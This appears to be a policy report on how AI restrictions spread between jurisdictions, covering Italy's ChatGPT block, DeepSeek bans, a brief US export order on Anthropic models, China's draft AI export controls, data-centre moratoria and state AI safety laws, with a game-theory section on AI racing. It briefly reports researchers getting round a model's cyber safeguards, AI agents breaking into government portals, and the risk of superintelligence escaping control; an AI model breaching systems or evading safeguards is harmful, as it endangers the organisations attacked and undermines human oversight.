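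Privacy authorities elsewhere reacted within days. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April and Spain's authority on 13 April. The French authority looked into complaints, and several German states sent OpenAI questions. Germany's federal commissioner, Ulrich Kelber, said a similar block was possible in principle. His Irish counterpart, Helen Dixon, warned against rushing into bans that would not stand up.

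No other European privacy regulator followed Italy in blocking ChatGPT, though all of them could have. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so no single national regulator was in charge of it, and each could act on its own territory under the same privacy law. On 13 April 2023 they set up a joint task force, which let each regulator respond without taking the risk Italy had taken.

On 12 April, the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had explained its use of data more fully, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

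The other regulators seem to have treated the Italian order as a reason to investigate ChatGPT themselves, as one would expect if regulators learn from each other. Some would probably have investigated anyway, since ChatGPT was new everywhere and already drawing complaints. Nobody can tell what they would have done if OpenAI had refused to cooperate, because the block lasted only four weeks and ended while their inquiries were still at an early stage.

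### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded free app in the American app store. The app sent users' data to servers in China. These were some of the main restrictions that followed:

| Date in 2025 | Where | What the authority did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Everyone |
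| 31 January | Texas | Banned the app on state devices | Officials |
| 3 February | Taiwan | Banned it in government departments | Officials |
| 4 February | Australia | Banned it on federal government devices | Officials |
| 5–6 February | South Korea | Several ministries blocked it on their computers | Officials |
| 6 February | Canada | Restricted it on federal government mobile devices | Officials |
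| 10 February | New York | Banned it on state devices | Officials |
| 15 February | South Korea | Suspended new downloads | New users |
| 27 June | Berlin | Asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany | Everyone, if they agreed |
| 9 July | Czechia | Banned it in public administration | Officials |

South Korea let downloads of DeepSeek resume on 28 April 2025, after the company had changed its privacy policy. No other restriction in the table is known to have ended. This is weak evidence that the others remain in force, since a government could drop a rule about its own phones without making the news.

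Seven of the ten measures apply only to officials. Such a ban is easy for a government to impose, because voters can still use the app and civil servants can use others. Many governments could also adapt an existing rule. Texas, Taiwan, Australia and Canada had banned the Chinese video app TikTok from government devices in 2022 or 2023, and DeepSeek raised the same worry about data reaching the Chinese state.

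The first six measures came within eight days, but a common shock could explain that, since all these governments saw the same app become popular in the same week. The Czech ban is a more plausible case of following, because it came more than five months after the launch, when Czech officials could see what many allies had done. The dates alone can't show whether that influenced their decision.

General blocks spread much less. South Korea's suspension came two weeks after Italy's order, but its regulator had questioned DeepSeek independently, and DeepSeek had admitted neglecting Korean privacy law. People who already had the app could keep using it. In Germany, the Berlin regulator left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the app, and they are not known to have done so.

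None of these measures restricted the model itself. R1 is open-weight, so American companies were soon running copies on their own servers without sending data to China.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it, to find and repair security flaws. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

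The order was an "is informed" letter. Export controls normally work through published lists of goods and technologies. This kind of letter lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain type of transaction, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter: a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule for cases where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

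American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it is how an export rule could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

The ban applied to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged on. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for all users worldwide, including Americans.

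The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method made the model identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. It also says that when Anthropic repeated the exercise, many weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same code, though Anthropic ran these tests itself and has an interest in the results. In the administration's account, reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

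Accounts also differ on what happened before the release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says Anthropic released Fable 5 without submitting it to a voluntary 30-day government test that the president had set up on 2 June. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test the safeguards in the weeks before the release. Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could have tested the model with officials outside the new scheme, which was only a week old.

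The order's legal basis was doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive answers to their questions, but never the weights or the code. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that such remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control it. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the order also applied to Canadians and Danes. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

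On 26 June Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the rules for Fable 5 unchanged and reserved the right to alter the list of approved organisations at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models.

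Reports differ on what limits remained on Mythos 5. FDD says that the department cancelled all restrictions, while ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* says that they were mostly dropped. FDD is probably describing the law, and ITPro what happened in practice. The licence requirement ended for both models on 30 June, and Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records the directive as revoked that day. But Anthropic said in its post that day that it had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, under the approval of 26 June, and was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners at home and abroad. The next day it added a note that access to both models was restored, without saying for whom.

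Mythos 5 had never been on general sale, so the remaining restriction was partly Anthropic's own choice. It is unclear whether a foreign partner could have regained access to the model in July if American officials had objected. The officials could no longer refuse a licence, but their recent letter showed that they could send another.

### What China proposed

On 7 July, a week after the order ended, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best AI models. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* says that Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai had taken part in meetings over the previous month. The talks covered both open-weight and closed models, and some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security crime and limiting who could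 invest in Chinese AI firms. Reuters' sources stressed that nothing had been decided.

The ministry published a draft jointly with the science ministry on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that Chinese firms may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six of the AI items as prohibited and 17 as needing a licence.

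The prohibited items include certain tools that write malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The licence requirement for large models is broader. It would apply to the core technology of any model that meets one of three tests:

1. Its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights.
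3. It ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology here includes weights, source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient.

The compute test would have covered no models when the draft came out. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter test covered four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

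The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers, who are short of chips, build models that use only a small part of themselves for any one task. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Take an invented model with two trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is only 12% of the compute threshold, yet the model meets the parameter test exactly. A developer could avoid the parameter test by building a slightly smaller model.

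The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency and worldwide use, but the draft does not name an organisation whose rankings count. Since rankings often differ, a model that came tenth on one narrow measure might need a licence.

The AI controls have wide exemptions. They do not cover technology that is already public, for instance through open-weight release. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, but installing it on servers abroad would count as an export. Developers who want to release new weights openly or run a model in their own data centres abroad may qualify for an automatic licence. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than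 core data, would also need a licence, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal report an exception if such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total and several other conditions hold.

The consultation closed on 15 November. China does not appear to have adopted the draft. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes it as a proposal. But one part took effect immediately, and since 16 October Chinese firms have had to register with the ministry before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of them. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

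### Was China following the United States?

The United States restricted an AI model for the first time on 12 June, and within four weeks Reuters had reported that China was considering doing the same. The timing suggests that China was responding to the American order. FDD describes the Chinese plan as "mirroring" the order, and TNW also sees a parallel. But both are Western commentators describing a resemblance, and neither cites a Chinese official who gave the order as a reason. The meetings on the Chinese plan took place over the month before 7 July, so some may have come before the order.

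The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is better evidence that Chinese officials had read foreign rules. The United States used the same figure in its abandoned diffusion rule, and the ministry said that it had referred to international practice. The June order contained no compute threshold, so this shows that China borrowed from American regulation in general, not from that order. No Chinese model had reached the threshold, so adopting it had no immediate effect on Chinese companies. The two tests that would affect them now are not in the diffusion rule.

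The draft also differs from the June order in what it restricts. Lutnick stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese ministry would let foreigners keep using restricted models but would control the weights and code. In that respect the draft is closer to the diffusion rule, which also covered weights, than to the order China is supposed to have followed.

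China also already had the means and motives to restrict AI exports. It has kept its export catalogue since 2001 and added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The 2020 listing shows that China had thought of controlling AI exports before the order on Fable 5, but also that it had already used the catalogue to respond to American pressure.

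One motive for the draft was to stop start-ups from leaving China. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. Under the draft, such a sale would need an export licence even if the company had already moved abroad. The concern about start-ups leaving predates the American order by half a year. The draft's 17 solar and biomedical items also have no connection with Anthropic. They make more sense as part of a plan to control the industries in which China is ahead.

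Chinese officials were worried about cyberattacks too. According to FDD, Chinese security firms had been calling for a domestic equivalent of Mythos, and Z.ai had already released products with similar abilities. Both governments therefore faced models that could help people break into computer systems, and this common shock could explain why each considered controls. The ministry's stated aims of preventing attacks on infrastructure and keeping AI under human control fit this account, though a government would probably give such reasons whatever its motives.

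The draft came out three and a half months after the American order ended. If China had been retaliating, it should have lost interest by then, as Spain did when Italy stopped checking its travellers. But officials need time to define 40 technologies, so an idea from June could easily have become a draft in October. And if China had learned from the order that such models are dangerous, or that a state can cut off foreign users overnight, it would still have known this after Lutnick changed his mind.

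China would probably have added AI models to its catalogue eventually. The American order may have led it to do so earlier and made the idea easier to defend, much as the Swedish checks did for Denmark in 2016. But the evidence for Denmark is a minister's letter to parliament, while for China it is so far only the timing and outsiders' impressions. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) calls the revision routine and says it is aimed at no particular country, but one would expect a state-run newspaper to say that whether or not it were true.

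### A turn to other models

Elsewhere, the American order seems to have encouraged people to look for models that the United States could not switch off. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model advertised as available across borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese developer Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" with its Fugu Ultra. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, argue that none of this was a coincidence.

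They may be right about the advertising, but large models take a long time to train. Z.ai must have been preparing GLM-5.2 for months, so the order can at most have affected when and how it was released. The claims about escaping export controls also come from companies with something to sell. Palantir, an American software contractor that advised customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate", also has something to sell.

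Graylin and Rosenwasser's usage figures show a trend that began well before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite as another sign of the shift to Qwen, came out in September 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around on price, so their choices are a poor guide to what governments or large companies do. Low prices probably explain more of the growth on OpenRouter than a restriction that lasted 18 days.

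There is some evidence of lost trust. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) relates that American technology executives told Politico the order had "unnerved" them and might undercut a government programme to sell American AI abroad. The executives too have an interest in fewer controls, but they were describing a problem with their own customers. In July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and 29 countries signed an agreement there to found an organisation whose aims include promoting open-source cooperation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same week.

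In the month after the order, China publicly courted foreign users while its commerce ministry discussed restricting their access. This makes sense if restrictions on models are strategic substitutes, at least for a country that wants customers. Each time the United States withdraws a model, China has more to gain by keeping its own available. The wide exemptions in the October draft suggest that Chinese officials did not want to lose that advantage.

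The draft nevertheless gave foreign users of Chinese models the same worry that the June order had given Anthropic's customers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said the new requirements could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies. He also found it unclear how the promised fast approval would work. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was "making clear that it can" shut off the supply, though it was not doing so.

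Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, an option Anthropic's customers did not have on 12 June. Kimi K3's successors may need a licence, so Chinese developers have a reason to publish their next large models before the draft becomes law.

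## Do limits on data centres and AI safety laws spread between neighbouring jurisdictions?

Limits on data centres have spread more slowly between neighbouring jurisdictions than AI safety laws, partly because neighbours often wanted the projects that others turned away. Serving an AI model to millions of people takes a data centre, a building full of computers that needs land, water and a great deal of electricity. If one government refuses permission, the developer can often build across the nearest border. A law requiring developers to publish safety information is harder to escape, because it can apply wherever a company offers its model. New York copied much of its AI safety law from California.

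### How Singapore's pause helped to build Johor

In 2019 Singapore stopped releasing state land for new data centres and halted their development on existing state land. It had approved 768 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity in five years, up from 307 MW in the previous five, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), the trade ministry's answer to a member of parliament. By 2021 Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data centres, which used about 7% of its electricity.

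The pause lasted three years. In 2022 the government invited bids for new capacity, but it offered only 80 MW and chose four operators.

The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, had 10 MW of working data-centre capacity in 2021 and over 900 MW at the end of 2025, according to data that Lim reports in *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. Deflection from Singapore is an obvious explanation, and *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), by the regional research body AMRO, says the pause "helped boost" investment in Johor. The report also credits cheap power, plentiful water and Malaysia's appeal as neutral ground between the United States and China. Land in one Johor technology park costs about S$5 a square foot, compared with about S$6,000 in one part of Singapore.

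A rough calculation suggests that Singapore's pause could explain only about half of the data centre capacity Johor was running at the end of 2025, even if every blocked project had moved there. At its earlier rate of about 154 MW a year, Singapore would have approved some 460 MW in three years. The pause's share could be higher, because demand was rising and Singapore might have approved more, or lower, because some projects would have gone elsewhere or never been built.

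Nearly all of Johor's growth came after the pause had formally ended. Singapore may still have deflected demand there, because it went on rationing capacity. In August 2026 it provisionally awarded another 200 MW, far less than bidders wanted, and the credit agency Fitch expected much of the unmet demand to go to Johor (BusinessToday, *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia*, 2026). But the worldwide AI boom also began in those years. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom*, traces the growth to AI demand from abroad and Malaysian officials' response to it.

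The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore, but its data centre industry grew much less than Johor's. One operator that had bought land in both places told Lim that it built in Johor first because approvals came faster there. Singapore's pause gave developers a reason to build elsewhere, but Johor still had to attract them. Singapore also promoted both places as partners, so it was not really trying to keep the investment for itself.

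### When did Johor start to refuse?

In April 2024 Johor set up a committee to check each data centre project's demand for water and power before the developer could seek planning permission. AMRO reports that the state rejected around 30% of the applications it received between June and October that year, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably.

Johor's water limits are strict in practice. Its 19 operating data centres asked for 73 million litres a day, and the state approved 21 million, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor’s treated water output*.

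A more famous restriction may have had less effect. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving "Tier 1" and "Tier 2" data centres, which have simpler infrastructure, because one might use up to 50 million litres of water a day, as The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments* reported. That figure is hard to believe, because AMRO estimates that 100 MW of capacity needs 4.2 million litres a day. At that rate, a data centre using 50 million litres would have a capacity of about 1,200 MW, more than the 1,110 MW of all the data centres operating in Johor in the first half of 2026. The ban probably blocked few planned projects.

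Johor's restrictions came about five years after Singapore's, a much longer gap than between the American steel tariff and the EU's safeguard. Johor wanted the data centres, at least at first. Suppose that each one brings the state benefits worth 10, and that the strain on water, power and public patience does harm worth 2 for the first, 4 for the second, 6 for the third and so on. Johor gains from the first four, breaks even on the fifth and should refuse the sixth. If it would have attracted three by itself, it has no reason to restrict until Singapore's pause sends it three more.

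In this example, each new data centre gives Johor slightly more reason to restrict, but the policy changes only at the end. After two years, an observer would have concluded that Singapore's pause had made Johor more welcoming.

Johor's ministers explain their limits by pointing to water, energy and the environment. That fits this account, but it would also fit a state that had boomed for different reasons. The ministers also still worry about losing investment. In a November 2026 speech, the chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said the state would not sacrifice people's well-being to attract investors, but also warned that Johor could miss out on opportunities if a joint economic zone with Singapore was delayed (The Straits Times' *Johor won’t sacrifice people’s well-being for data centre investments* (2026)).

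Data centre development may move to Thailand next. An analyst at the property firm Savills already sees more interest in sites there as Malaysia tightens its scrutiny, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). It will be hard to tell how much of any shift is due to Johor's own rules, because the American chip controls of November 2026 affected the same market. A property consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) described investors as more selective since then.

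### Amsterdam and Dublin

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted new data centres in July 2019, the same year as Singapore. In 2020 they allowed new ones again, at designated sites and with limits on power. In February 2022 the Dutch national government stopped issuing permits for the largest data centres for nine months. It then eased the restriction by allowing them at two sites in the north of the country, but nowhere else.

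Ireland limited data centres through access to the electricity grid. They used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider a new centre's location and whether it could supply its own power. The national grid operator then signalled that it would connect no more centres around Dublin until about 2028. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections for developers that provide generation or storage to match their demand.

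Both countries had a local reason to act because their grids were crowded, so the similar dates are weak evidence that either of them, or Singapore, was following another. The Dutch case does show a way to deal with displacement that a group of independent countries lacks. Projects that Amsterdam turned away could go to another Dutch town, but the national government could then make one rule for all the towns.

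### New York and the other states

New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on new data centres on the last day of its session in June 2026 (Hallum, *New York State Lawmakers Pass One-Year Data Center Construction Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and had done neither by 23 November (WXXI News, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). A separate moratorium, which she imposed by executive order on 14 July, is now in force.

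Governor Hochul's order lasts up to a year unless she renews it, and covers data centres that can draw at least 50 MW. The bill lowers the threshold to 20 MW and exempts only data centres used for public research. It also contains permanent rules, including separate electricity and water rates for data centres and a requirement to use 90% renewable energy by 2040, according to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). If Hochul signed the bill unchanged, those rules would stay in force after the moratorium ended.

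Maine's lawmakers acted first, passing a bill to pause data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it (Higgins, in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*). New York's legislature chose the same 20 MW threshold. Its drafters may have taken the figure from Maine's bill, or campaigners active in both states may have supplied it.

New York cannot have been reacting to projects displaced by another state's moratorium, because no other state had one. Hochul said she did not want higher utility bills, depleted water or noise, and she was impressed by the scale of 30 applications already pending in New York. She also had an election coming, and voters supported her pause by two to one in an August poll, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). But in another poll only 2% of likely voters called data centres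 their most important issue, so few people would choose a candidate because of the pause.

People raised the fear that data centres would go elsewhere mainly as an argument against restricting them. In May, Hochul had rejected a flat moratorium because she did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. Bruce Blakeman, her Republican opponent, accused her of creating a hostile atmosphere for business. Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, told Higgins that data centres would move to states with friendlier rules.

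If Jha is right, New York's neighbours can gain tax revenue and construction jobs from its pause, and they have less reason to copy it until their own grids are under strain. At least 15 other states are still considering a ban or moratorium, though proposing one is much easier than passing it into law. Data centres have become unpopular across much of the country, which is a common shock, and the other states may also have learned from New York that a governor can impose a pause and campaign on it.

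Illinois has struggled to pass even milder rules. Its POWER Act would regulate data centres' use of water and energy without a moratorium, but it failed in the spring session and again in the autumn. According to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026), the bill's House sponsor answered "everything" when asked what was still unresolved. The disputes were over issues such as diesel generators, labour and payments to local communities, which can arise within one state whatever its legislators expect Indiana to do.

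### From California to New York

Copying is easier to see in the laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns.

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's SB 53, three months earlier. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amendments brought it much closer to SB 53.

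| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

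New York kept the shorter reporting time and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. It dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only item in the table that could have kept a product off the market.

Hochul said when she signed New York's law that it built on California's and would give the leading technology states a common benchmark. She named the state she was following, which is the kind of evidence missing for data centres. The case is unusual, though, because New York's legislature had acted before California's governor did. California's law gave New York a text to settle on, and the resulting law was weaker than the one New York's legislature had first passed.

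AI companies had asked for consistent rules across jurisdictions. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, but said it would prefer a federal standard.

### Why a disclosure duty travels differently

A company can publish one safety plan and use it in every state that requires one. Let F be the cost of meeting the first law and e the small extra cost of meeting another that matches it. The cost of complying with n laws is then

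F + (n − 1)e if they match, and nF if each demands something different.

With F at 10 and e at 1, three matching laws cost a company 12, and three different ones cost it 30. Once California has acted, a company therefore has little reason to fight a similar law in New York but a strong reason to fight a different one. Moving its offices to Texas would not free it from these laws as long as it wanted customers in both states, so a legislature can pass a matching law without much fear of losing investment. The political scientist David Vogel called a related pattern the California effect, after the state's car emissions rules, which other states adopted and carmakers learned to meet.

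When a developer publishes its safety plan for California, people in Ohio can read it too, so Ohio gains little by requiring the same document again. A matching disclosure law is easy to pass but partly redundant. A later state that wants to achieve more has to add requirements, as New York did with its 72-hour reporting deadline, and each addition makes the states' laws less alike.

Disclosure duties do not always spread, even when companies can comply with them cheaply. On 20 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI services display a warning that their answers may be inaccurate. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. ChatGPT already shows such a warning, but trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta still lobbied against the bill, and stopping it did not require a threat to leave the state. Hochul called the bill an "inflexible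 one-size-fits-all approach" that might violate free speech.

When a limit pushes investment elsewhere, neighbouring jurisdictions can gain by not adopting it. Under New York's data centre order, other states could attract the data centres it blocks and collect taxes on them. Such limits should spread when neighbours run out of capacity for more data centres, as Johor eventually did. New York's AI safety law produces a document that other states can already read, so similar laws should spread when lawmakers want the authority to enforce the document themselves.

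### How far does this carry over to independent countries?

American states, unlike China and the United States, act under a government that can overrule them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, about a week later. Still, state legislatures know that Congress could replace their rules with a national one, and companies that dislike having many state laws can lobby for that.

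States in a federation also risk less by going first than independent countries do. If New York loses a data centre to Pennsylvania, it loses some revenue, but the two will not go to war over it. Singapore and Malaysia are a better guide to the risks between countries because they are independent and have long quarrelled about water.

Even their limits are weak evidence about restrictions on AI itself. Singapore was short of land and power, and its pause began three years before ChatGPT appeared. For about two years, Malaysia's federal government has turned away applications for data centres unrelated to AI, according to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, so it was reserving scarce power and water for AI. It has not said clearly what counts as an AI data centre, and one consultant warned that every operator would claim to run one. In Ireland a developer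 can satisfy the regulator by supplying its own power, which does not limit what the computers are used for.

Distance also matters less for training a model than for serving users. Data centres that serve users in Singapore often need to be within 50 to 100 kilometres to avoid delays, which helps to explain why the displaced projects went to Johor. No user is waiting for an answer during training, so a company can look for power and permission on another continent.

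## Would other states follow one that limited its own frontier AI development?

No government appears to have capped the compute that its own developers may use to train a frontier model, so there is no case of a rival following or refusing to follow. The nearest rules regulate large models but let developers build them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and puts extra duties on its developer (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), but it sets no upper limit on training compute.

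A state that capped AI training would be restraining itself, and as with a halt in weapons tests, a rival would need a reason to stop too.

### What is racing alone worth?

Suppose two states can each either restrain their frontier development or race, which means developing as fast as they can. The table shows what a state gets from each choice.

| A state's own choice | The other restrains | The other races |
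|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 3, a rival that sees the first state stop will stop too, because it gets 4 when both stop. The first state can foresee this, so it has good reason to stop first and get 4 instead of the 2 it gets when both race. If racing alone is worth 5, the rival keeps racing and the first state gets 0, so a first state that foresees this won't stop.

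If the other state races, the benefit of restraining is 0 − 2 = −2 in both cases. If the other state restrains, the benefit is 4 − 3 = 1 in the first case and 4 − 5 = −1 in the second. Restraint is therefore a strategic complement in both cases, meaning that its benefit is higher when the other state also restrains, but in the second case a state does better by racing whatever the other does.

Even when the payoff from racing alone is only 3, two states that decide at the same moment may both race. Restraint is the better choice for each state only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to restrain itself too. If one state visibly restrains itself first, the other no longer has this doubt.

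The payoff from racing alone depends mainly on the value of a lead and the chance of disaster. Suppose a lead is worth 6 if nothing goes wrong, and a disaster would cost the racing state 10. Then

payoff from racing alone = 6 − 10 × (chance of disaster)

The rival's expected payoff from continuing development is 5 if the chance of disaster is 10%, and 3 if it is 30%. The rival matches the first step once it believes the chance is above 20%. If a lead were worth 8, it would match only if it believed the chance was above 40%.

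If an accident in the racing state would also make the other state lose 10, the state that stopped has more reason to want its rival to stop. The racing state's own payoff is unchanged, so it has no more reason to do so. If the harm would fall mostly abroad, the racing state has less reason to stop. For example, if it would lose only 5 in a disaster, a 30% chance of one leaves racing alone worth 4.5.

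### The case for following

A rival might follow because it fears the same disaster. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China and the United States both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If such a system escaped human control, it could threaten everyone, whichever country built it.

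But a danger affects a government's choices only if the government believes in it, and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Part of the danger became more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government pages, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The article reports that both governments worry about cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI-assisted biological weapons. Those worries could lead a government to test its models more carefully without making them smaller.

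A rival might also feel less need to restrict its own AI development once the first state stops, as a country may cut its emissions less when others cut theirs. This objection is weaker for AI because much of the danger to a state that continues alone comes from its own models, and another country's caution does not make those safer.

The first restriction may also change what the rival believes. The leading state knows most about the newest models, so if it gives up profit and prestige to stop, it has probably seen something worrying. Suppose the rival's government thinks there is a 20% chance that frontier AI is very dangerous. It puts the risk of disaster from racing alone at 40% if so and 5% if not. Its overall estimate is 12%, so it values racing alone at 4.8 and would not match the restriction.

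Now suppose the leader stops, and that leaders stop 60% of the time when they have found serious danger and 10% of the time when they have not. The rival should then raise its probability that the leader has found serious danger from 20% to 60%. Its estimate of the risk rises to 26% and the value of racing alone falls to 3.4, so the rival stops too.

However, a leader might stop because its research has stalled, because it is short of electricity, or because it wants to freeze the contest while it is ahead. Reagan suspected something similar when Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests in 1985. If leaders would stop 40% of the time without finding any danger, the rival's estimate rises only from 20% to 27%, racing alone is still worth about 4.5, and the rival continues.

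The leader could answer this suspicion by publishing what it found, so that the rival's scientists could check it. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI, which gives each a reason to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But detailed evidence that a model is dangerous may also help a rival build one like it.

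Finally, a rival that races because it fears losing has less to fear once the leader stops. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but that American talk of a race could provoke it into doing so. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public statements from China that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

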